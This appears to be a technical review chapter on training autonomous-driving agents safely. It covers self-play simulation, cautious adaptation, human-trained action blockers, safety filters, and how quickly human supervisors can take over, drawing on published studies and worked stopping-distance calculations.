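Since 2025, developers have been able to train agents on far more simulated driving. In self-play, a single policy controls all the cars in a scene, so the surrounding traffic improves as the agent does. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that one self-play system, Gigaflow, covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days of training. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites Gigaflow as driving more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents after training. The paper's own attempt to reproduce Gigaflow, intended for later use in the Estonian city of Tartu, did not reach that performance.

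The 3 million kilometres come from an evaluation in which policies trained by self-play also drove the other cars. Distelzweig and colleagues trained policies by self-play for up to 100 billion steps and then tested them among cars with other kinds of controller. A policy trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among simple rule-based drivers. Further training did not steadily reduce that higher rate.

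They also tested a policy in 1,000 busy scenes taken from Waymo's recordings, where a scene scores zero if the agent causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. The agent averaged 59.5 out of 100 among copies of itself, 46.7 among rule-based drivers and 38.8 among cars replaying recorded human driving. The last figure slightly understates the agent's ability, because a replayed car follows its recording even if something is in the way. But the agent also did worse among the rule-based cars, which do react to it. It had adapted to how its copies drive. If they always give way at a narrow gap, for instance, it can learn that pushing through is safe. Engineers should therefore keep some kinds of driver, as well as some kinds of road, out of training and use them for testing.

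One remedy is to make the copies differ. In Gigaflow, each car draws its own reward weights at the start of an episode, and the policy receives these weights as an input, so one network can produce both patient and pushy drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues consider this effective but resource-intensive. Wu and colleagues also vary the reward weights, along with the size and handling of the vehicles, and they add rule-based road users. Their policy scored 94.2 out of 100 on val14, a standard test built from recorded scenes, slightly ahead of Gigaflow's 93.8. These scores are weak evidence of how the policies handle difficult situations, since a planner can do well on val14 just by following its lane and checking for collisions.

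On InterPlan, a harder test with construction zones, accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians, the same policy scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner and 42.1 for a self-play policy from Distelzweig and colleagues. On a larger set of 335 scenes, the same policy scored 95.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions that were its fault, which implies that it still caused one in about one scene in twenty. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the test scenes resemble what the policy had practised, so the result mainly supports building these hazards into the simulator.

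The same work complicates the lesson from MetaDrive about generated maps. A policy trained on just five artificial CARLA towns had an average safety score of 0.722 across all the test locations, close to the 0.740 of the best of the five policies. Wu and colleagues attribute this to everything they randomise apart from the map. That is plausible, because the MetaDrive agents met many roads but only rule-based traffic. However, the two studies measure different things, and each of the newer scores is based on about 100 scenes per location with replayed traffic. If adding more roads no longer improves test results, an engineer should try varying the traffic and the vehicle too.

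### Practice in scenes rebuilt from recordings

Self-play at this scale uses exact positions and speeds, not camera images. An agent that drives from cameras needs realistic pictures, which can come from recorded drives. For *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) picked out risky clips of dense traffic and rebuilt each as a separate three-dimensional scene. They used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can quickly render from new viewpoints.

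Their policy begins by imitating human drivers. Training then alternates between trial and error in the rebuilt scenes and more imitation, which keeps the driving humanlike. The reward consists only of penalties for hitting a moving object, hitting a static object, straying too far from the human driver's path, and pointing too far from the human's direction. In rebuilt scenes not used for training, the policy collided a third as often as imitation-based methods.

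Each of the four penalties also ends the episode, because the rendered images become unreliable once something has gone badly wrong, so the agent can practise recovering only from small errors. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, so the agent can't learn how people respond to it. Training in rebuilt scenes also doesn't always help. It raised the at-fault collision rate of one of Da Col and colleagues' two models.

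### Learning to be cautious in advance

Even an agent trained in a varied simulator will eventually meet something on the road that the simulator did not include. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) proposed CARL, a method for handling such situations cautiously. They compare it to a person in an unfamiliar rental car, who drives slowly and takes wide turns until she knows how the car responds.

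CARL first trains a set of neural networks in simulation, five in the driving test. Given the car's state and an action, each network predicts a range of possible next states and the chance of a catastrophe, which in this test means touching the edge of the road. Every practice episode uses a car of a different width, and the agent is not told the width, so the networks have to allow for several possible outcomes of the same action. Catastrophes do not end these episodes, so the networks have plenty of examples of them to learn from.

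In the new environment, a planner generates hundreds of candidate action sequences, each 25 steps long, and uses the networks to simulate each one many times. For a sequence A, R(A) is the average predicted reward. The danger term, g(A), is the fraction of networks that predict a chance of catastrophe above a threshold β at each step, summed over the sequence. The planner chooses the sequence with the highest R(A) − λg(A).

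In the driving test, the penalty weight λ was 50,000 and β was 0.5. If one network in five flags a single step, g(A) is 0.2 and the penalty is 10,000, while the bonus for reaching the goal is only 100. One warning therefore rules out a plan if the planner can find another with none. If every plan has warnings, the planner picks the one with the least predicted danger, so the method can't guarantee safety. The car carries out only the first action of the chosen plan. CARL then adds the outcome to its data, updates the networks and plans again. Its predictions become more definite as it learns how the new car behaves.

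The driving test took place in a simulated miniature town, where the car had to turn right at a corner. The cars in training were 0.05 to 0.1 wide in the simulator's units, and the widest test car was 0.2. With that car, only CARL managed the turn, though it still sometimes hit the edge of the road. The other methods hit the edge in nearly every episode. One of them used the same kind of networks and kept learning the same way but had no danger term, so CARL's caution seems to explain its success. A second version of CARL, which judged each plan by the worst half of its predicted rewards and had no catastrophe labels, failed with the widest car.

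The cautious agent drove more slowly and swung wider, occasionally reversing to complete the turn. With cars of familiar width, it earned slightly less reward than the other agents. Lowering β to 0.25 made it even more cautious, and it performed much worse. It often didn't turn at all, and then sometimes ran into other edges of the road that it had never encountered in training. Distelzweig and colleagues also found that a policy collided slightly more often on a cautious setting than on its normal one, probably because it hesitated in dense traffic.

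Zhang and colleagues varied the car but not the road, and the corner they used had no other traffic. Their test is good evidence that an agent can prepare for a vehicle that responds in an unfamiliar way, but it doesn't show that an agent can prepare for its first roundabout.

### Does simulated danger resemble real danger?

One objection to training in simulation is that simulators get people, sensors and cars wrong. According to *SPACeR* (2025), self-play policies tend to drift away from human behaviour and so may be unable to coordinate safely with people. In a comparison by Wu and colleagues, a model trained directly on human driving produced the most realistic simulated traffic, scoring 0.766 for realism. SPACeR, which rewards self-play agents for resembling a model of human drivers, scored 0.741, and Wu and colleagues' own policy, which used no human data, scored 0.740. That policy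 also receives exact positions, whereas a real car would have noisy sensors. In RAD, the simulated car follows a simple geometric model that leaves out tyre grip.

Simulation may only need to teach the agent to recognize danger. The agent could then learn the rest on the road while avoiding situations it has learned are dangerous. CARL is built on roughly this idea.

The reply is convincing for geometric dangers. An agent can learn from a very crude simulator that two cars must not occupy the same space. But an agent also needs to recognise danger several seconds ahead, and that depends on things that simulators get wrong. The car in the hill-crest example needed about 29 metres to stop on a dry road, but it would need 50 on a wet road where it could brake at only 4 metres per second squared. An agent trained only on simulated dry roads would treat a gap of 35 metres as safe in the wet. The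 self-play agents had a similar problem with people. They were penalised for collisions throughout training, but what they learned about avoiding collisions depended on how the other cars in the simulator drove.

If randomised practice includes slippery roads and drivers who do not give way, the agent's predictions will allow for them. CARL coped with a car twice as wide as any in its training. But nobody knows in advance whether the real road is close enough to the simulated range, and Wu and colleagues think randomisation alone does not fully solve the problem of real tyre friction and suspension.

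The claim that a sense of danger learned in simulation will protect people on an unfamiliar road is a reasonable hypothesis, but it still needs testing on one. It has the least support from real vehicles. Wu and colleagues leave tests on physical vehicles to future work. RAD's lower collision rate comes from rebuilt scenes, and CARL's result with a wide car comes from a simulated town. *REAP* (2026) is about transferring a parking policy from rebuilt scenes to a real vehicle, but a parking car moves so slowly that it can nearly always stop in time. The Waymo car that detected floodwater and drove into it anyway is another reason for doubt.

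### Deciding what to leave for the road

While crashes on held-out types are still falling as the engineer adds layouts, more simulation costs less than human supervision and puts nobody at risk. When crashes stop falling, the individual failures are worth examining. If they involve an element that the simulator lacks, such as a roundabout, the engineer should add it so that the agent first encounters it in simulation. The simulator should also include a new city's map, speed limits and traffic density, which Wang and colleagues' policies learned largely in simulation.

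The agent has to learn from real driving whatever the simulator cannot represent well enough, such as how this particular car brakes on a worn surface, how its cameras perform in low sun, and how local drivers negotiate a merge. The engineer should still consider how each remaining failure would unfold. If the agent tends to pull out too early at a junction, a supervisor may be able to stop it by braking. If it tends to take the crest of a hill too fast, the supervisor may see the danger only when it is too late to brake, so the engineer should train that fault out in simulation.

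## Blocking dangerous actions before they are carried out

Even after thorough practice in simulation, an agent still has some dangerous habits when it reaches the road, and there are some dangers it has never encountered. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue in *Trial without Error* that heavy penalties for crashing are not enough on their own, because the penalty comes after the action. Without prior knowledge, an agent learns to avoid a catastrophic action only by trying it or a similar one. A larger penalty discourages the agent more strongly from repeating the action but doesn't make it learn any sooner. If hitting a pedestrian is unacceptable even once, something has to stop the action before the car carries it out.

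### Does an agent have to crash to learn?

The argument applies to model-free agents, which learn from the results of their actions without learning to predict those results. It also assumes that the agent starts with no knowledge of the danger. This is rarely quite true of driving agents in 2026, because they have usually copied human drivers or practised in simulation.

Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone can accurately simulate how people respond to a machine, and safety matters most when the agent deals with people. They say imitation gives the agent a much safer start, but the agent's policy will still differ from the human's in some situations, and later trial and error can introduce catastrophic actions that the human never took. A pretrained agent may therefore have gaps in its knowledge, but this does not show that it must crash to learn.

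An engineer could also penalise near misses, so that the agent learns about collisions by coming too close to other cars. This works only for dangers the engineer has thought of.

Model-based learning challenges the argument more seriously, because a model-based agent learns to predict what its actions will do and can reject an action without trying it. Saunders and colleagues accept this, noting that chemists know to avoid some substances no human has ever been exposed to. But the agent still needs data to learn its predictions from. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues tested the idea in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), using two grid games where the catastrophe was stepping into fire or water. Their agent explored at random for 50 episodes to learn a predictive model, planned with the model for 150, and then continued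 with ordinary trial and error for 1,000. It had 49 catastrophes in the first game and 100 in the second, compared with 162 and 188 for a purely model-free agent.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that offers a mathematical guarantee. It starts with a cautious policy, which an engineer obtains from recorded data or a simulator. Before each action, the method adds the harm already done in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if the agent took this action and the cautious policy then took over. The estimate is higher wherever the method's model of the world is uncertain. The agent acts only if the total is below a fixed budget; otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action.

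Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected harm stays within the budget throughout learning. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is itself safe in the real environment, which is hard to justify on a road unlike any in the data. Catastrophes also remain possible, because the proof limits only expected harm.

The original argument holds for penalties alone, but it is too strong if it means that every agent must cause a catastrophe before it can avoid one. To avoid the first catastrophe, an agent must learn of the danger from something other than its own accidents on the road, and on an unfamiliar road a human supervisor may be the only one who knows of it.

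### From supervisor to blocker

Saunders and colleagues propose a scheme in which the supervisor sees the current state s and the agent's proposed action a at every step. If the action is acceptable, it goes ahead. If it would be catastrophic, the supervisor substitutes a safe action a*, and the agent receives a penalty r* instead of the reward that a* would have earned. The penalty discourages the agent from proposing the dangerous action again. Without it, the agent would attribute the safe action's reward to its dangerous proposal.

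Each decision also becomes a training example, consisting of the state, the proposed action and whether the supervisor blocked it. The engineer uses these examples to train the blocker, a classifier that predicts whether the supervisor would block a given action. When the blocker does well on examples it wasn't trained on, it permanently replaces the supervisor.

The blocker gives every proposed action a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. Allowing a catastrophic action is much worse than blocking a safe one, so the engineer starts with a very low threshold, which blocks many actions, and raises it only until the agent can learn its task.

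A blocker learns from actions that a person stopped, so a catastrophe doesn't have to happen to provide a training example, as it does for the danger classifier in Kenton and colleagues' lava game.

### Three Atari games

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari video games and defined a catastrophe for each. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. Two of the researchers supervised the agent for 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down. The blocker then screened the agent's actions for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

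Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the scheme, agents caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, which would still be far too high for a car.

The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with different networks and a different learning algorithm, and even by an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. An engineer who replaces the agent may therefore be able to keep the blocker, at least when the danger is this simple.

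The researchers chose only locally avoidable catastrophes for these tests, because a supervisor then needs only to see the danger coming, not to be skilled at the game. They expected the scheme to be more useful against catastrophes of this kind than against others in driving, too.

An early blocker for Road Runner kept deaths rare for most of the training, but the agent's behaviour went on changing and eventually took it into situations that looked unlike the blocker's training images. The blocker let fatal actions through there, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of 20,000 frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. They also suggest bringing the human back whenever the agent's situations start to change. In driving, a new road layout could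 suddenly cause the same failure, because it changes the blocker's input even if the agent's policy stays the same.

Successful blocking can also leave the training data incomplete. In Space Invaders the agent starts on the left, and once the supervisor had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it was safe from penalties. Collecting examples at the other two barriers would have taken the supervisor an estimated 70 hours. The researchers solved this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. Engineers who train a blocker for driving should likewise start some drives close to each kind of hazard.

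### Why a penalised agent repeats old mistakes

An agent may still need blocking after it has learned from penalties. Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that received penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked after the human phase. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in a whole episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the rate levelled off above zero.

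The agent might have attempted catastrophic actions because random exploration occasionally produced them, or because it was forgetting what it had learned. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers counted the catastrophic actions that the blocker-protected Pong agent attempted with and without random exploration, and with learning switched on and off.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning on | Learning off |
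|---|---|---|
| Random choice among likely actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the random choice did not help while the agent was still learning. Switching off learning did help, which is strong evidence of forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

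In a short conference version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) explain how this happens. Once the agent learns to avoid a danger, its new experience contains no examples of it. Training keeps adjusting the network to fit that new experience, and nothing in the training preserves what the network learned earlier. Eventually the agent tries the dangerous action again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it. The blocker doesn't have this problem because its training has stopped.

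This result comes from one game and one learning algorithm. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a grid game with lava, where an agent without protection reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training. The experiment was not designed to test for forgetting, and random exploration could also explain the result.

A driving agent that keeps learning over months of uneventful motorway traffic could forget what it learned about cyclists at junctions, so a good earlier record is weak evidence of how it will drive now. The engineer can switch off learning before the car drives alone, or keep the blocker running for as long as the agent is learning.

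### What the supervision costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour as C = t × ρ × N, where C is the total time the supervisor spends watching and t is the average time per observation. N is the number of catastrophic proposals the blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the supervisor must go through for each one.

In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which multiply to 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. N was small because the danger was easy to recognise, and ρ was small because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone.

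After about 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the supervisor had begun with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 300 eight-hour working days, to teach the blocker one very simple rule.

The blocker therefore takes longer to train when the agent is better, because a better agent rarely does anything worth blocking. Practice in simulation is useful because it removes most of the dangerous actions, but the supervisor then has to wait much longer for each one that remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-prepared agent proposes one catastrophic action per 1,000 km and averages 40 km/h. Each example then takes 25 hours of supervised driving, and 120 examples take 3,000 hours. A real road also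 has many kinds of danger, and the blocker needs examples of each.

An agent can also take a long time to encounter some dangers. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, it might need 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would have to supervise it for at least a year.

Still, training a blocker takes much less human time than supervising the whole of training. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues compare 4 hours of labelling with 125 hours of continuous supervision. The saving may be larger. They labelled about 40,000 frames in 4 hours, and at that rate the full 5 million frames would take 500 hours, unless the two totals count frames differently.

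One way to reduce the labour is to collect dangerous examples early or in simulation, using an agent that seeks out catastrophes. Another is to make each label more informative. Prakash and colleagues trained one blocker on the actions of their planning agent and another on those of an ordinary agent. With 1,000 labelled steps, the blocker trained on the planning agent matched the human's decisions 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the other, probably because the planning agent encountered more varied situations. With blockers in place, the agents that began with planning had 7 catastrophes in one game and 22 in the other, compared with 54 and 157 for the ordinary agents.

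The supervisor can also skip familiar stretches. In *Parenting* (2019), Frye and Feige tested an agent that pauses for approval with probability p^f, where f is the number of times it has already asked in similar surroundings. It therefore always asks in a new place, since p⁰ = 1, and asks less often as the place becomes familiar. In a small grid world with water, an ordinary agent drowned about 2,300 times on average before it learned the best route. With p set to 0.99, the new agent drowned 0.6 times on average and asked 49 questions. With p set to 0.5, it asked about half as many questions and drowned 15 times. The agent also needed to ask fewer questions in new grid worlds after being supervised in others. However, the "human" in these tests was a program that always answered correctly, and the agent could wait as long as necessary for an answer.

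### What carries over to a car

Saunders and colleagues could slow their games down for the human supervisor, which isn't possible with real traffic. The supervisor in Pong took 0.8 seconds per observation, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 11 metres in that time, so software has to do the checking if every action is to be checked.

Software also works with slightly old information, since cameras and computers take time. A "shield", a program that rules out unsafe actions, therefore has to allow for what may have changed since the latest observation. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops shields that can cope with delayed observations and tests them in a grid world and in the CARLA driving simulator.

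Choosing a substitute action is harder. In Pong, the blocker always replaced a catastrophic action with "up". In Space Invaders, it let the agent move but removed the shot. Driving has no equivalent substitute that is safe in every situation. Braking hard may save a pedestrian in front of the car but cause a collision with the lorry behind it, and whether the car can swerve depends on who is in the next lane. In Road Runner, the blocker made the agent choose again, which helps only if one of its other options is safe.

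*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows how much can depend on the action substituted for a blocked one. One of its filters can be proved to work because the simulated car is always safe once it has stopped. The proof would fail on a motorway, where stopping in a live lane is not safe. A learned filter without such a proof still greatly reduced violations during training. Wendl and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier method for relying on an emergency stop that can in effect "stop time" in any state.

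Driving actions are also harder to label correctly. Whether pulling out is catastrophic depends on what the oncoming driver does next, which the supervisor has to guess. Some labels will be wrong, and in Road Runner a modest number of wrong labels made a large difference.

The division of labour still applies. A person can recognise a danger that no engineer wrote down, and software can apply that judgement at every step without getting tired. But the software needs a substitute that takes account of traffic, and it has to work on roads where nobody has labelled anything yet.

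### Filters that calculate where an action leads

A safety filter is any program that checks the agent's proposed actions and replaces the dangerous ones. A blocker does this by imitating a person. Most recent filters for driving instead predict where a proposed action would take the car, using either explicit rules or a learned model.

A filter with explicit rules can handle an unfamiliar road shape if it receives that shape as input. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a filter that represents the edges of the road as connected line segments, which is more precise and less cautious than the outlines other methods use. The filter was tested on a driving agent whose training was deliberately left incomplete. The agent had many collisions on its own, and the filter prevented all of them in the tested scenarios, taking less than 25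 milliseconds per step. The filter's rules cover only the edges of the road, so it does not protect against misjudging another driver.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) reports a test of a filter on unfamiliar layouts. The agent learned to drive a simulated miniature racing car on five tracks with gentle left-hand corners. It then drove on three tracks with much sharper corners, including right-hand ones, which it had not encountered in training.

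At each step, the filter considers three emergency manoeuvres: braking to a stop with the wheels straight, fully left or fully right. It calculates h, the clearance from the track's edge that the best of them would leave. It then picks the action closest to the agent's own that keeps h at the next step at or above (1 − γ) times its current value. A cautious filter with γ = 0.08 lets h fall by at most 8 per cent per step, so 1 metre can shrink to 0.92 metres. A permissive filter with γ = 0.55 lets it shrink to 0.45 metres.

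The agent crashed in 45 of 60 laps on the new tracks without a filter, but completed all 60 with either filter. The filters did not make the agent any better prepared for the corners, but their calculations did not depend on its training. The cautious filter added about one second to each lap of roughly 30 seconds.

Borquez and Fisac then made the track slippery, lowering the friction coefficient from 1.05 to 0.6, without updating the filters. The unfiltered agent now crashed in every lap. With the permissive filter, it crashed in 10 of 60 laps, because the filter still calculated stopping distances for a surface with good grip. The cautious filter prevented all crashes, because its wider margin happened to be large enough to make up for the error in stopping distance.

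Borquez and Fisac also tested a filter that becomes more cautious when the scene looks less familiar. It completed every lap on the slippery track and was half a second faster than the cautious filter. But it could not detect the loss of grip. It became cautious at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and grip happened to matter most there. On a wet road with ordinary bends, the same filter might stay permissive when it should not. The researchers acknowledge that the results are preliminary and come only from simulation.

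### Filters that learn what is dangerous

Filters that use explicit calculations need a reliable description of the scene, and they cover only the dangers someone has defined. Learned filters can pick up subtler patterns from data, such as how aggressive the surrounding traffic is, but they can fail on unfamiliar roads for the same reasons the agent does.

*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) reports the most encouraging numbers. Its filter uses the first moments of a drive to estimate conditions such as traffic density and how aggressive other drivers are. It then makes a pessimistic prediction of how much room the car will have beyond a safe distance that grows with speed. It tests many possible sequences of actions in a simple model of the car and accepts only those that keep this margin positive. If it finds none,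 the car brakes in its lane.

Tomashevskiy developed the filter on a motorway merge in a simple simulator and then tested it on three other layouts. The collision rate fell from 11.76 to 0.34 per cent on a motorway, from 6.18 to 0.49 per cent at an intersection and from 7.94 to 0.35 per cent on a racetrack. In a separate test on the merge, a fixed safety rule reduced collisions from 17.52 to 6.72 per cent, and the full method reduced them to 0.21 per cent. Adapting to conditions therefore seems to help considerably.

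The new layouts may not have been very demanding, though. In the comparison across layouts, agents without the filter collided in 14.76 per cent of cases on the merge, more than on any of the other three layouts, and the filter reduced this to 1.88 per cent. The method also keeps updating its predictions while the agent drives, so the results may include some learning on the new layouts. Tomashevskiy calls the experiment a stress test and does not claim that the filter will work everywhere.

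A learned predictor can also inform the agent's choices without blocking any of them. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), the agent receives a prediction of future violations along with its other inputs. When agents trained on one collection of recorded drives were tested on another without further training, those with the prediction performed better than those without it. This suggests that the benefit carries over to unfamiliar data, but the agent can still take a dangerous action despite the prediction.

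Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show how a learned filter can fail in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their filter uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. In one example, a simple simulated car must stay out of two areas, but the training data never show it entering one of them. For an action that would take the car into that area, the world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this prediction will allow the action.

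Seo and colleagues' remedy is to train several predictors and treat strong disagreement among them as a danger in itself, so that the filter steers away from situations it cannot predict. They set the limit on disagreement so that most recordings of familiar situations pass, using recordings that the predictors have not trained on. This controls how often the filter rejects a familiar situation by mistake, but it cannot guarantee that the filter will notice every unfamiliar one. They tested the method on tasks with a robot arm. A car on a new road faces a further difficulty because it may be unable to retreat to a familiar situation.

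*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares each of the world model's predictions with the sensor readings that follow, and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. This could help on a slippery road, where the car stops responding as predicted, but only if the errors show up before the first emergency.

A filter that is too cautious also causes problems, because it refuses safe actions. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a filter can distinguish only what its compressed description of the scene preserves. If a safe state and a dangerous one have the same description, the filter must either refuse both or accept both. Among three designs, the one with a separate network trained only on safety labels mixed up the fewest states, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

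Anyone who relies on a filter should therefore test it separately from the agent, on road layouts held out from training. The tests should also include lower tire grip and different traffic, and count both the safe actions the filter blocks and the dangerous ones it allows. They should cover dangers outside the filter's definition of failure, too. For example, a filter that measures only the distance to other vehicles would have let the Waymo car drive into the floodwater.

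## How early a supervisor must take over

Some dangers get past every filter because nobody defined them or because the filter's model of the road is wrong. The supervisor has to catch these at full speed in real traffic. How early the supervisor must act depends on how far the car travels before a human correction takes effect.

### The time budget

The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, judge that it needs correcting, and move a hand or foot before the car can respond. If the supervisor takes T seconds to do this, the speed is v and the braking deceleration is a, the car travels vT + v²/(2a) before it stops.

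A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) takes about 14 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the supervisor needs 1 second to notice, judge and act, the car travels another 14 metres before braking and stops in about 28. If the supervisor needs 2.5 seconds, it travels 35 metres before braking and stops in about 49. If a pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead, the faster supervisor stops the car 7 metres short of the pedestrian, while the slower one starts braking just before the car hits the pedestrian at almost 50 km/h.

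Steering errors can leave even less time. Suppose the car is 1 metre from the kerb and drifts towards it at a 5-degree angle. At 50 km/h its sideways speed is 13.9 × sin 5°, or 1.2 metres per second, and it reaches the kerb in about 0.8 seconds. At 20 km/h it takes about 2 seconds, so a supervisor who reacts in 1 second has about 1 second left to steer back.

| Speed | Stopping distance, 1 s reaction | Stopping distance, 2.5 s reaction | Time to reach the kerb |
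|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 8 m | 16 m | 2.1 s |
| 30 km/h | 13 m | 26 m | 1.4 s |
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 49 m | 0.8 s |
| 80 km/h | 57 m | 91 m | 0.5 s |

These figures assume a dry road and brakes that work instantly, so real distances are somewhat longer. They also show why a threshold that suits a program may not suit a person. The rule-based expert in *Learning from Mistakes* takes over when it predicts a collision within one second. At 50 km/h, one second leaves just enough room to stop before a stationary obstacle if the supervisor reacts instantly.

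### How quickly people take over

The most detailed figures for trained supervisors on real roads are about ten years old. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed reports filed by companies testing self-driving cars in California, covering September 2014 to November 2015. Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times for 652 system failures. On average, the test driver took control about 0.83 seconds after the car's alert.

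That is fast, but timing started with the alert, so the figure leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem. An agent that misjudges a gap in traffic usually gives no alert, because its own estimates show nothing wrong. Reaction times also vary, and two standard deviations above the mean is 1.9 seconds for Google's drivers and 2.6 seconds for Mercedes-Benz's. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) notes that California required companies to report reaction times only in early versions of the annual report, which is probably why newer figures are hard to find.

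Ordinary drivers take longer. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* gives an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, and 2.72 seconds for 520 takeovers from the research literature. Averages in the individual research studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of that spread comes from what the drivers were doing. Many experiments let people look away from the road until the car alerts them, and *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* finds that a side task generally lengthens the takeover. A supervisor who is watching the road should take over faster than these drivers, but one whose mind has wandered may not.

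A supervisor also needs time to bring the car under control after taking the wheel. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, a simulator study that gave 40 drivers either 3 or 5 seconds' warning of an obstacle, Li, Xuan and Li (2023) divide a takeover into reaction, control and recovery phases. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.1 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.9 seconds to regain control. At 50 km/h, a car covers 97 metres in those 7 seconds.

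People who react quickly may still do the wrong thing. In the tests behind *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, more than three-quarters of drivers accelerated and steered instead of braking after the automation failed. A third of those drivers later believed they had braked. Half of all participants said they had not seen the visual warning on the central console. The results are preliminary, but they are a good reason to train supervisors until braking is their first response.

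Two cars tested for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* behaved much like the car in the kerb example. When their steering systems could not handle a situation, they signalled the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane. Even the Californian test drivers would, on average, have reacted too late. Alarms therefore have to come early enough for a person to respond, and until they do, the supervisor has to watch the lane without waiting for one.

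A ready, well-trained supervisor can respond in 1 second when the danger is obvious. Planning for 2.5 seconds leaves some time for noticing the danger and for doubt, but the worst case is longer.

### Acting before the error is visible

Whether a catastrophe is locally avoidable depends partly on how quickly the supervisor reacts. Suppose the agent pulls out of a side road, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, and the front of the car is 3 metres from the path of traffic. If the supervisor brakes after 1 second, the car travels 1.3 metres in total before stopping. If the supervisor brakes after 1.5 seconds, it travels 2.9 metres and stops just short of the traffic. If the supervisor waits 2.5 seconds, the car has already travelled more than 6 metres and is across the lane.

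A supervisor can wait for a visible error if there will still be time to correct it. Otherwise, the supervisor has to act on a forecast of the error.

Before a hill crest, a supervisor must act on a forecast because any hazard beyond it is still hidden. In the earlier example, a car crosses the crest at 72 km/h and finds a stationary queue 20 metres ahead. With a reaction time of 1 second, a supervisor can stop within 20 metres only if the car is travelling at 40 km/h or less. Slowing from 72 to 40 km/h at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared takes 46 metres, and the car travels another 20 metres during the supervisor's reaction time. The supervisor must therefore decide to intervene about 66 metres before the crest.

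The supervisor only has to check whether the car could stop within the visible stretch of road, not guess whether there is a queue. If the car could not stop in that distance, the agent has already made a mistake, even if there is no queue. The same check works at a bend hidden by a hedge, or near a parked bus that could hide a pedestrian.

Other forecasts depend on knowing the agent's habits. If an agent tends to enter roundabouts in the wrong lane, the supervisor should take over on the approach, because correcting the lane among circulating traffic is much harder. When the agent or the type of road layout is new, nobody knows its habits there yet, so the supervisor should intervene earlier than experience with other agents would suggest.

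### Speeds, routes and the order of layouts

The time budget can be used to set a speed limit for training. If the supervisor can see 30 metres of clear road and needs 1 second to react, the car can stop in time from about 53 km/h. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the limit falls to 34 km/h. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, these limits fall to 43 and 30 km/h respectively.

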